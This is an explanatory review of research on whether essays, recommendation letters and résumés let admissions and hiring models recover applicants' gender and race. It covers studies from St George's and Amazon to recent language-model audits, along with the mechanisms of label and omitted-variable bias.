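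The researchers represented each kind of text by its TF-IDF weights and its mix of 20 topics. They gave each model either no text, the personal essay, the supplements, the letters, or all three. They trained each of these five versions with and without the 13 demographic features, for a total of ten models.

All ten used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the features, such as whether the weight of "research" exceeds a certain value. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

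The researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the applicants to predict whether the university had admitted them, counting waitlisted and withdrawn applicants as not admitted. The models then ranked the other 2,983 applicants by their predicted chance of admission. Lee and colleagues call the top tenth of each ranking, about 298 people, the "top pool". The university admitted about 7% of applicants across its early and regular rounds, so it had probably admitted around 200 of the 2,983.

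### How well the models predicted decisions

This table gives each model's AUC for predicting admission:

| Text given to the model | With gender and race | Without gender and race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.809 |
| Personal essay | 0.887 | 0.804 |
| Supplements | 0.887 | 0.829 |
| Letters | 0.884 | 0.796 |
| All text | 0.892 | 0.821 |

In the model without text, removing gender and race cut the AUC from 0.884 to 0.809. Adding all the text raised it to 0.821, recovering about a sixth of the loss. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the text had no real effect, was 0.102. Adding only the supplements raised the AUC to 0.829 (p = 0.045).

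Oddly, the supplements did better alone than with the other texts, likely because thousands of extra word features gave the trees more chances to fit noise in the training data. The letters alone lowered the AUC, with almost the same p-value (0.046) as the supplements' gain. Changes of 0.01 or 0.02 are probably close to the smallest that a test with 200 admitted applicants can detect.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the supplements helped because one prompt invited applicants to discuss their identity, so the answers replaced some of the missing demographic information. The table gives this some support. The supplements added 0.020 when the model lacked gender and race, but only 0.003 when it already had them. If they mainly showed talent or interest in the university, the two gains should have been about the same.

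Adding all the text to a model that included gender and race raised the AUC by only 0.008 (p = 0.303). Lee and colleagues were surprised that the gain was so small. They think grades, test scores and activities may already convey most of the same information, but they note that word counts miss nuances a human reader would notice.

### Who reached the top pool

The next table gives the percentage of each top pool who were women, who were URM applicants, and whom the university had actually admitted.

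| Text given to the model | Women, with gender and race | Women, without | URM, with gender and race | URM, without | Admitted, with gender and race | Admitted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Personal essay | 46.8 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 16.7 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Supplements | 44.8 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 21.1 |
| Letters | 46.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 14.7 | 28.9 | 16.1 |
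| All text | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.2 | 21.4 | 29.4 | 18.7 |

Removing gender and race from the model cut the share of underrepresented minority (URM) applicants in its top pool from 64.2% to 16.1%. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) reports that URM applicants made up 16.3% of the regular-round pool that season and 51% of those admitted, at what appears to be the same university. The model without gender and race therefore put URM applicants in the top pool about as often as random selection would have, while the model with both put in a larger share of them than the university admitted.

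The drop was so large because URM status was a strong predictor of these decisions, which the university made when it could still consider race. The regular-round figures imply that it admitted about 16% of URM applicants and 3% of the others. URM status alone would predict admission with an AUC of 0.68, by the formula for a single yes/no predictor. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in admission rates.

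Adding all the text raised the URM share by 5.3 points, to 21.4% (p = 0.12). Because the pools are so small, the margin of error on that gain is about 6 points either way, so the text may have recovered none of the 48 points lost or as many as 12. The study therefore rules out a nearly full recovery, but not a modest one.

### Pronouns and the share of women

Adding the recommendation letters to the model raised the share of women in the top pool from 45.8% to 57.5%, or about 35 more women. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to gendered pronouns, which they say the letters "presumably" contain.

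The explanation is plausible because a language model can identify gender almost perfectly from letters that keep their pronouns, and gender would have helped predict admission. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, studied 2019–20 applicants at what seems to be the same university. In their test sample, women were 29.2% of applicants but 45.3% of those admitted. Predicting admission from gender alone would give an AUC of about 0.59.

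But removing gender and race had lowered the women's share by only one percentage point, from 46.8% to 45.8%, so little gender diversity had been lost, although Lee and colleagues describe the text as recovering it. The rest of the form, such as intended major and activities, may have been enough to keep women near the top. The personal essay and the supplements each lowered the women's share by about four points, even though personal essays also reveal gender fairly well.

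If pronouns had only replaced the missing gender column, the share should have returned to about 46.8%, but it rose far above that. One possible explanation is that race was missing too. URM status has a large effect on who reaches the top in a model with both gender and race, and gender could matter more in a model without race. A model trained with gender but not race would test this, but Lee and colleagues didn't include one.

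Other results are harder to reconcile with the pronoun explanation. The model with all the text used the same letters, yet its top pool was only 48.1% women. Adding the letters also lowered the AUC and reduced the share of admitted people in the top pool from 19.1% to 16.1%, whereas a useful new predictor should have raised both. Other words in the letters might have hurt the predictions more than the pronouns helped, but the study doesn't show that they did.

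The models may not have received the pronouns. Lee and colleagues' stemmer turns "his" into "hi" but leaves "she" and "her" alone, so pronouns would survive that step, but the researchers don't say whether they also removed stop words. They also didn't train a classifier to predict gender from the processed letters, which would have settled the question.

Pronouns are one possible explanation for the difference between 57.5% and 46.8%, but chance is another. The difference has a p-value of 0.008, but it is the most striking of many comparisons, and the test doesn't account for how much a model's ranking can change when researchers train it on slightly different data. Lee and colleagues measured this in the 2024 paper by training one model on 1,000 random resamples of the training data. Only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, so more than half of any one top pool depended partly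 on chance. Applicants can trade places without changing the share of women, so this doesn't prove that the 57.5% was due to chance.

### Why the text may still reveal race

The essays and letters may still contain information about race, even though adding them to the models didn't restore the URM share. The models predicted admission, and Lee and colleagues never measured how well the text predicts race.

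A phrase that only suggests an applicant is URM changes a model's prediction less than data on URM status would, and most applicants use no such phrase. Suppose a phrase in an essay raises the chance that its writer is a URM applicant from 16% to 40%. If the university admits 16% of URM applicants and 3% of others, a model with no other information would predict an admission rate of about 8% for people who use the phrase (0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 3%). That is above the average of 5%, but only half the 16% it would predict if its data showed that the applicant was URM.

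In the 2024 paper, removing race from the model left a top pool that was 20% URM. Also removing sex, socioeconomic status, parents' education, citizenship and type of school lowered that to 15%. Several of these features are known proxies for race, but keeping them all raised the URM share by only about five points. So information about race can remain in a model's input but do little to restore the original ranking.

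The type of model also matters. Lee and colleagues used the default settings of a common software package, which normally build 100 decision trees with at most seven yes-or-no splits each. The model therefore has at most 700 splits to cover hundreds of form features and thousands of words. Racial cues in essays are rare and spread over many different words. A word that 1% of URM applicants use would appear in the files of about 19 people in the training data, and the university would have admitted about three of them, which is too few for the trees to learn much from.

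A classifier trained to predict URM status would detect cues to that status more easily than the admission models could. It would have about 1,900 URM applicants to learn from, while the admission models had only about 800 admitted applicants of all races. It would also learn the cues directly rather than through their effect on admission.

The way the researchers prepared the text may have hidden some cues. They counted single words, so "Black girl" became two separate, much less informative words. Removing non-letters may also have damaged words such as "mamá", depending on how the software treats accented letters. An embedding could preserve both the phrase and the accented words.

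The experiment shows that the texts, in this form, were a poor substitute for a race column. Lee and colleagues conclude that colleges wanting similar diversity will probably need the temporary staff who read applications to recover the missing information by hand.

### Replacing test scores and ending affirmative action

The university in the study of 2019–20 applicants used to sort applicants into three pools by test score, and its readers started with the top pool. When the pandemic closed test centers, it needed another way to decide whose files to read first. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a model on 80% of 13,248 applications, without SAT or ACT scores. They made the model's top pool the same size as the old one, 1,509 of the 2,650 applicants in the test sample.

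| Top pool | Share of all admitted applicants it contained | URM | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test applicants, for comparison | – | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| Sorted by test score | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| Model with sensitive attributes | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Model without sensitive attributes | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |

Once again, removing race lowered the URM share to the share in the applicant pool, even though the model used 375 features taken from applicants' own descriptions of their activities and honors. The model did not use letters or essays.

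The women's share also fell, by 8.5 points, while in the later study it hardly changed. The earlier top pool contained more than half of the applicants, and the researchers removed more features, including family income, religion, citizenship and region, but neither difference obviously explains why the women's share fell so much more. If the earlier result is more typical, the 45.8% in the later study may be partly luck, and there could be more for letters to recover than that study suggests.

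In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues simulated the end of affirmative action with 59,833 regular-round applications from four seasons. They trained their model on the first three seasons and tested it on 2022–23, as an admissions office would have to do. They left out letters and other uploaded files. This time they defined the top pool as the top 20% of the ranking.

| Features removed from the model | URM | Low-income | First-generation |
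|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% |
| Race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Race, sex, family background, citizenship and school type | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Removing race from the model raised the top pool's average test percentile from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The rankings also became less stable, and the share of applicants consistently in the top 20% fell from 9% to 5%. Removing intended major, which the university also had reason to consider, changed the URM share by only one percentage point.

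The university might have considered race less when choosing its waitlist, so the researchers repeated the test with models trained to predict whether an applicant was admitted or waitlisted. Removing race still lowered the URM share. All three studies use applications and decisions from before the Supreme Court's ruling, so they can't show what happens if applicants write more about their identity or if colleges change what they look for.

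### Earlier models that used letters

Graduate programs began using letters in such models much earlier. GRADE, short for Graduate Admissions Evaluator, predicted which PhD applicants the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin would admit. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) report that it cut review time by at least 74%, though a person still looked at every file.

GRADE's inputs didn't include gender or race, but they included residency status and the applicant's previous universities, which can be proxies for national origin. The software stemmed the words in the letters and removed stop words, probably including pronouns. It then combined each applicant's letters and reduced them to 50 numbers with latent semantic analysis, which groups words that tend to occur together. Any information about gender would have had to come mainly from the remaining words, which indicate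 gender much more weakly than pronouns do.

Waters and Miikkulainen tried the same method on statements of purpose but dropped the statements because they didn't improve the predictions. Only 58 of the final model's 427 features had nonzero weights. Using so few features makes a model easier to inspect, but it may discard a signal spread weakly across many features.

The letters affected GRADE's predictions. *A machine learning approach to graduate admissions* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that words like "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. These words describe the strength of the recommendation and the applicant's research experience, but any of them could also favor one gender if recommenders use it more often for one gender than another.

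In a December 2020 statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department said it had phased out GRADE, citing its potential to encode bias. A critic named Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that letters and personal statements give disadvantaged applicants a chance, and that GRADE "throws that out completely". GRADE did leave out personal statements, but it used the letters.

Schumann, Counts and colleagues (2019), in *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem*, built a similar classifier for another large computer science program. They measured each letter's length and counted words from five lists, including standout, ability and research words. They removed stop words but included the applicant's sex to check whether the classifier had learned biased decisions.

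The classifier correctly predicted the decisions for 77.8% of PhD applicants and 89.2% of master's applicants. Always predicting rejection would have been correct for about 80% and 97%, since the program admitted about 20% of PhD applicants and 3% of master's applicants. Of the master's applicants the classifier predicted would be admitted, only 13.1% were. How it used the letters is therefore weak evidence of how the program made its decisions.

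Zhao and colleagues studied 717 applications to two master's programs at Fordham University. Software scored each letter for emotion and tone, and research assistants rated how positive, relevant and specific it was. Letters alone were modest predictors of admission, but adding them to the rest of the file improved the predictions, and the best model was 89% accurate. A model that receives only such scores can't infer gender from pronouns, but the scores can still differ by gender if recommenders write differently about women and men.

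In economics, letters seem to matter more. Bai, Esche and colleagues analyzed PhD admissions from 2013 to 2019 in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (2022). A score combining subjective ratings and features of the letters mattered more for admission than scores on the GRE, the standard graduate entrance exam. Recommenders who wrote several letters had more influence, and their letters were more informative. GRADE and the undergraduate word counts did not directly include who wrote each letter, so they may have missed much of what makes a letter persuasive.

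Letters can also help a group of applicants whose letters are weaker on average. Zhao and colleagues cite research on undergraduate admissions at Berkeley in which underrepresented students had weaker letters, yet including letters improved their admission outcomes. A model trained only on the average strength of letters could miss this benefit, for example if letters help readers understand an applicant's circumstances.

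### Newer ways to represent the text

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2023 essay and letter experiment that uses embeddings or large language models on real admission decisions. Zeng and Shen used both in 2025, but on synthetic applicants, so their model can't show how a university's past treatment of women or URM applicants affects the use of text.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, from September 2026, is the closest later work on real applications. The researchers had a language model convert the files of 7,462 applicants to a public policy master's program into 216 measures, such as the strength of endorsement in letters and the severity of grammatical errors in essays. They used these measures to compare similar applicants and estimate how AI-written essays affected admission. They didn't test whether the text could replace gender and race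 when those were removed.

The study suggests that language models can capture some of what word counts miss. The researchers combined a language model's scores for seven qualities, including clarity, voice and leadership, into one score that had a correlation of 0.70 with admissions officers' ratings of the same essays. They had fitted the combined score to those ratings, so the correlation might be lower elsewhere.

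The same dataset could support a better version of the 2023 experiment. The dataset includes letters, essays and decisions from three admission cycles before ChatGPT could have affected many essays. Researchers could train one classifier to predict gender or race from the text and another to predict admission, then retrain both many times to see which differences persist.

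## How gender signals in text become biased scores

Gender can help a model predict past ratings or decisions for two reasons. The raters may have favored one gender, which is called label bias. Or the raters may have been fair, but the model's input lacks a relevant trait that is more common in one gender. The model then uses gender as a proxy for the missing trait, and the resulting bias is called omitted-variable bias.

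### Label bias at St George's

A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as an admissions officer's rating. Labels are biased when they differ systematically from what the institution wants to know. Isley and colleagues cite the example of an algorithm that predicts health spending as a measure of medical need. It underestimates the needs of Black patients because White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients.

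One of the earliest cases in admissions comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where vice-dean Geoffrey Franglen began writing a program in the 1970s to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote rules that imitated them. Staff rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage and made offers to about 70% of those they interviewed, so the screening decided most outcomes.

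In 1979 the school ran the program alongside its human assessors, and the program's results matched theirs 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Two lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

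Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, wrote that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced the bias already in the school's selection. This is label bias in its simplest form, although Franglen wrote the rules by hand and the program used entries on a form, not essays. Agreement with past decisions is also a poor test of fairness, because if the staff marked women down, a program that treated women fairly would have agreed with the staff less often.

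Lowry and Macpherson rejected the possible defense that a foreign name stood in for something relevant, such as weak English, because everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of the language. In *Figure it out*, Younge (1995) reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants got in through clearing, the process that fills leftover places after exam results come out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. These students had the grades, and their late admission made the student body look diverse, which helped to hide the problem.

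### How much of the bias reaches the score

Isley and colleagues worked out how much of the bias in a set of labels a model will reproduce. They start with a swap test, which compares a model's scores for the same file rewritten with male cues and with female cues:

bias = average of (score of male version − score of female version)

A positive number favors men. The test is modeled on correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

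Suppose that past raters gave every man b points too many and every woman b points too few. Let p be the probability, judging from the text, that an applicant is a man. A model that predicts these ratings as well as possible will add b × p − b × (1 − p), or 2bp − b, to the score it would have given if the ratings had been fair. It adds b points when the text makes it certain that the applicant is a man, subtracts b points when the applicant is certainly a woman, and adds nothing when the text reveals nothing about gender and p is 0.5.

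Rewriting a file from female to male raises p but leaves the constant −b unchanged, so the constant cancels out of the difference:

bias = baseline + 2b × (shift in p)

The baseline is the bias the same kind of model would have if it learned from fair ratings. The other term is the gap in the ratings, 2b, multiplied by how far the swap shifts the predicted gender. If the model's input contained no trace of the changed words, this shift would be zero and the swap would add nothing to the baseline.

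Admissions officers score the master's applications from 4 to 20, and most applicants get between 10 and 17. For these applications, the baseline was −0.67 points, and the shift was 0.912 because the embeddings reveal gender almost perfectly.

| b, in points | Gap added to the ratings (2b) | Predicted bias of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | About 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | +3.89 |

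In the last row, appearing to be a man instead of a woman raises an applicant's score by about 3.9 points, more than half the range that contains most applicants' scores.

### Why fair ratings can still produce a biased model

The negative baseline means a model trained on the officers' actual scores gave the same file a lower score when the applicant appeared to be a man. The officers may have favored women, but Isley and colleagues think omitted variables are a better explanation.

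Suppose fair raters add two points for public service experience, which 60% of women and 40% of men have. If a model can detect this experience, it will add two points for it, and knowing gender won't improve its predictions. If a model can't detect the experience but can identify gender, it predicts best by adding 1.2 points for every woman and 0.8 for every man. It then favors women by 0.4 points in a swap test, although the raters treated men and women alike. It also underrates men with public service experience and overrates women without it.

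Isley and colleagues prove a general version for linear models, which multiply each number in the embedding by a coefficient and add up the results:

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + s₃α₃ + …

Here s₁ is the average change in the first number when a file goes from female to male, and α₁ is that number's coefficient. If the number rises by 0.3 and its coefficient is −2, it contributes −0.6 points. A number contributes only if it changes with the gender cues and the model uses it to predict scores. This can happen even if the labels are fair.

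To check this explanation, the researchers added 396 measures of things the officers look for, such as grades in particular courses and how strongly each letter endorses the applicant. The larger model's baseline bias was close to zero, even though it still had the embeddings and so could still identify gender. If the officers had simply given women extra points, the bias should have remained. This is good evidence that missing information caused the baseline bias, but it doesn't rule out subtler unfairness, such as officers giving too much weight to experience that is more common among women.

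The explanation also changes the meaning of the table's second row, where b = 0.37. There, the bias against women in the ratings cancels the baseline, so the swap test shows no difference. But on average the model would still score women about a third of a point too low and men about a third of a point too high. A university that relied only on the swap test would conclude that the model is fair.

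The swap test also misses label bias that reaches the score through implicit cues, because it changes only the explicit ones. Without explicit cues, the embeddings still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2%. At that AUC, about 30% of the gap in the ratings would carry over into the average scores of real women and men, if the predictions follow bell curves and half the pool is women. At b = 2.5, those averages would differ by about 1.5 points, but a swap test on those files would give a result of zero.

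### Adding bias to real scores

Isley and colleagues then tested the label-bias formula on the 1,112 applications. They treated the officers' scores as the truth, then added a random amount averaging b to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's. For each value of b they tried, from 0 to 2.5, they trained a linear model to predict the altered scores from the embeddings and some structured data, with no gender column. Every applicant's prediction came from a model that hadn't trained on that applicant's file.

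The measured bias matched the formula almost exactly. The researchers also considered a hypothetical program that admits the top 20% of the model's ranking, about 222 people. As b grew, the share of women in this group fell steeply, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The group's average true score also fell, because the model replaced stronger women with weaker men.

The fall is steep partly because selecting only the top of a ranking magnifies a gap in average scores. In a pool that is half women, with scores that follow a bell curve, women make up about 33% of the top fifth if their average is half a standard deviation below men's. Their share falls to 18% if the gap is one standard deviation and 3% if it is two.

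A model can also select fewer women than the biased raters would. Its predictions vary less than the ratings do, since it can't predict everything that affects a rating. A one-point gap between men and women might be half a standard deviation in the ratings but a full standard deviation in the predictions, which would cut women's share of the top fifth from 33% to 18%.

Isley and colleagues added the bias themselves, so they could measure how much lower the admitted applicants' true scores were as a result. A university with biased ratings usually can't do this because it has no fair ratings to compare them with. Since the files are real, the experiment also shows that ordinary essays, letters and résumés contain enough information about gender for a model to reproduce almost all of a bias in its labels.

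The experiment can't show how biased real raters are. At b = 2.5 the artificial gap is five points, over two-thirds of the range that contains most applicants, and women nearly disappear only with a bias that large. The bias is also unusually simple because it depends only on gender. The formula assumes the same thing, so the close match is mainly a check on the mathematics and the fitted model. Real raters might mark women down only in some cases, such as when a woman has a strong mathematical background. The officers' original scores may also contain errors or biases, although the researchers found no sign of a general preference for either gender.

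Isley and colleagues didn't test race. The formula would apply to any two groups, but using it for race would require measuring the baseline and the shift for race. The shift could be much smaller in essays, most of which don't mention the writer's race. If the shift were 0.3, a model would reproduce 30% of a racial gap in the ratings through the swapped cues, compared with 91% for gender.

### The same effect in other models

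Researchers have found a similar effect in the synthetic résumés that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used to compare embeddings. According to *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), the dataset uses real biographies from the web and gives each invented applicant a fair score, based on qualifications and occupation, and a biased score, which applies a penalty to women. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, point out that a model can learn such a penalty by using gender cues in the biographies.

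Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models on the penalized scores and compared their rankings with the fair ones. Of the 100 test applicants with the highest fair scores, 51 were women, judging by the reported percentages. With the original biographies, the models put 90 to 98% of the men in this group in their own top 100, but only 35 to 47% of the women. When names, pronouns and titles were removed, the figures were 78 to 86% for men and 61 to 71% for women. The researchers chose the models' settings partly to keep women's and men's scores similar, so settings chosen without that aim might have produced a larger gap.

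This dataset can't fill the gap in the evidence on race. It includes another set of scores that penalizes one ethnic group and favors another, but an applicant's ethnicity determines only the photograph, not the biography.

Label bias can also spread beyond the task in which it arose. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. In each test, a language model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered a growing share of the preferences to favor the job that matched the person's apparent gender, trained standard reward models on them, and used those reward models to choose training examples for language models. The more preferences they altered, the more often the language models recommended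 the stereotypical job. The language models also recommended stereotypical films more often, although the altered preferences were only about jobs.

### Amazon's résumé model

The best-known case in hiring is harder to classify than St George's. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which together were meant to rate candidates from one to five stars. The models used about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

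By 2015 Amazon had realized that its system wasn't rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the system neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

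The usual explanation for the penalty on the word "women's" is label bias, meaning that Amazon had favored men and the models learned to do the same. Isley and colleagues argue that omitted variables could have produced the same penalty. If the models lacked information about a job-relevant skill or experience that was more common among male applicants, they could have learned to penalize "women's" even if every past hiring decision had been fair.

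Some details in Dastin's report fit this argument. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as coding in various programming languages, and they often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The models evidently captured little of what made someone good at the work. But poor or biased labels could also have caused these failures.

The shortage of women in the data may also explain the bias, depending on what the models were predicting. Suppose that 80% of applicants are men and the company hires 10% of each gender. If a model compares hired applicants with rejected ones, the word "women's" won't help it predict who was hired, because the word is equally common in both groups. A model that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past employees may count the word against an applicant simply because few employees' résumés contain it. Dastin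 doesn't say which kind Amazon built. In controlled tests on other data, Ceccon and colleagues found that label bias harmed fairness much more than underrepresentation did, so a shortage of women alone is a weaker explanation if Amazon's models learned from hiring decisions.

Amazon could have tested the omitted-variable explanation by giving the models better information about each applicant's skills and checking whether the penalty for the word "women's" disappeared, as the baseline bias did in the master's data. Without the models or the hiring records, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

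## Language models as readers and writers of applications

The programs at St George's and Amazon reproduced patterns in their institutions' own records. A university that prompts a general language model to score an essay gives it no past decisions to copy, so the model relies on associations from its training text, which the university can't inspect. Applicants and recommenders now write with the same models, so these models also affect which signals an application contains.

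### How a model infers identity without labels

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of texts, and facts about the writer help it predict. An essay that opens with a quinceañera is more likely to mention an "abuela" later than one that opens with a bar mitzvah. A model that uses such clues predicts better, even if nobody has labeled the writers' ethnicity.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, summarize two attempts to find information about a writer's identity inside language models. Lauscher and colleagues (2022) recovered the gender and age of people who had written social media posts and reviews, using probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. Chen and colleagues (2024) found signs of the user's age, gender and ethnicity inside a Llama 2 chat model. However, they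 used conversations that a language model had made up to fit each identity, so their probes may have detected stereotypes rather than the way real people write.

### GPT-4o's guesses about student essays

A simpler test is to prompt a model for the writer's traits. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer the gender and first language of American students in grades 6 to 12 from 5,592 essays. These were argumentative essays on six set topics, such as cell phones at school and distance learning, not personal essays.

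GPT-4o could answer "male", "female" or "uncertain". It rarely guessed a gender, but it was usually right when it did. On average it correctly identified the gender of about 7% of all the writers and left 92% unlabeled.

High accuracy on so few essays doesn't show that GPT-4o is especially good at this. The best classifier in the 2020 study of University of California essays was right 77.5% of the time when it labeled everyone. If its scores followed bell curves, it would have been right about 97% of the time on the 8% of essays with its most confident predictions.

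Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the same effect with names. They gave several tools the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned a race to only half of the voters, and 89% of its labels were correct. On that easier half, the conventional classifier pyethnicity was correct 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 91% of the voters, and 79% of its labels were correct.

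Some of Haiku's missing labels were refusals, and the rest were mostly answers of "Unknown". A university shouldn't take either as a sign that the model ignores race, because its score can depend on an applicant's race even when it doesn't give a label.

GPT-4o guessed first language far more often, doing so for nearly every essay. But most of the students were native speakers, and always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. On the summer projects topic, only 26 of 875 writers were non-native speakers, and GPT-4o made about 115 errors, so it must have labeled at least 89 native speakers as non-native. It was probably treating weak writing as a sign of a non-native speaker.

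### Whether the guesses affected the scores

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the essays from 1 to 6, in separate sessions, and found little gender bias. But GPT-4o had correctly identified the gender of only about 410 students, so this is a weak test of how it scores essays that make the writer's gender obvious.

First language mattered more. Among students whose first language GPT-4o had identified correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers. This gap nearly disappeared among the other students.

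The inference may not have caused the errors. The students whom GPT-4o classified as non-native probably made more mistakes in English, and those mistakes may have affected its output directly, without any inference about the writer. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for the human score, which weakens this explanation, but one overall score can't separate grammar from the quality of an argument.

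It is also unclear whom the errors hurt. Some of the average errors in the paper's regressions are negative, but the paper doesn't say whether a negative error means that a score was too high or too low. The study is therefore evidence that GPT-4o scored recognizably non-native writers less accurately, but not that it scored them too low.

A study of real application essays had more reassuring results. According to CU Boulder, researchers trained AI models to imitate human readers who had looked for personal qualities such as leadership in short essays. The models assigned these qualities fairly evenly across demographic groups, though women were slightly more likely to be credited with "prosocial purpose", meaning a wish to help others. Because these models were trained on human readers' judgments, the result may not apply to a general model that receives only a prompt.

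### Names in simulated admission decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested whether a model uses what it infers about race. They gave small language models profiles of invented applicants to 20 American universities. Each profile contained a grade average, the number of campus clubs, the number of strong recommendation letters and a name typical of one racial group. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to admit the applicant.

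Google's Gemma 2B favored White and Asian names. The researchers measured the bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants of four races and calculating the standard deviation of the four decisions, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. They averaged the standard deviations over all profiles and multiplied by 100 to get a bias score. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

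Gemma scored 13.5. A profile on which the four decisions disagree contributes either 43 or 50, so the decisions must have disagreed on 27 to 31% of profiles. Some of this disagreement may come from the individual names rather than race, since two White names could also produce different answers.

Instructions to be fair didn't help. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised Gemma's score to 19.6 and cut its acceptance rate by 25 percentage points. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.1. Other wordings brought the score close to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected nearly everyone.

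The researchers had more success editing the model's internal state, which in Gemma is a list of 2,048 numbers at each layer. They searched for a part of that list, called a subspace, that carried the race suggested by the name. To test a candidate, they ran the model on two applicants and combined the results:

new state = first applicant's state outside the subspace + second applicant's state inside it

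If the subspace carries only race, the model should now decide as if the first applicant had the second applicant's name. With the best subspace, it did so in 85% of tests. That subspace had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the full state, so it may well have carried other information.

Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across all races. In another version, they removed the subspace.

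| Gemma's acceptance rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by a name | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| The same, with the subspace averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| The same, with the subspace removed | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Race stated outright, no editing | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57%, and removal cut it by 81%. Both methods were also tried on a similar hiring task, using a subspace found for that task. There, averaging cut the bias by 38%, but removal made the model reject every applicant.

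The subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the researchers reformatted the profiles as bulleted lists, and the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced bias no more than averaging the model's whole internal state. A university that used this method would therefore have to find and test a new subspace whenever it changed its prompt.

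In the last row of the table, white applicants did best when a name suggested their race and by far the worst when the prompt stated it. Explicit and implicit cues to the same attribute can evidently push a model in opposite directions, so an audit that changes only the stated race could get the direction of the bias wrong.

Gemma 2B is tiny by current standards, and the profiles contained no essays. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* found that language models treat applicants' socioeconomic background inconsistently, but it also left out essays and recommends that later studies include them. No published study seems to have tested whether a current frontier model's admission decision changes with the racial cues in an essay.

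### Dialect and other features of the writing

Kearney and colleagues studied text closer to a personal essay because they used people's own writing. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their gender, ethnicity and age. After each conversation they added a question with an objective answer, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor or what starting salary suits a described job. Everyone's conversation was followed by the same questions, so a consistent difference in the answers between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

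Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion were very sensitive to users' race and gender. In some subject areas, their answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. The test would flag only about 5% of questions by chance.

Many of the differences were small, however. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, but the largest average salary gap between any two groups was just over $400. The gender differences also varied in direction. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, but both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits.

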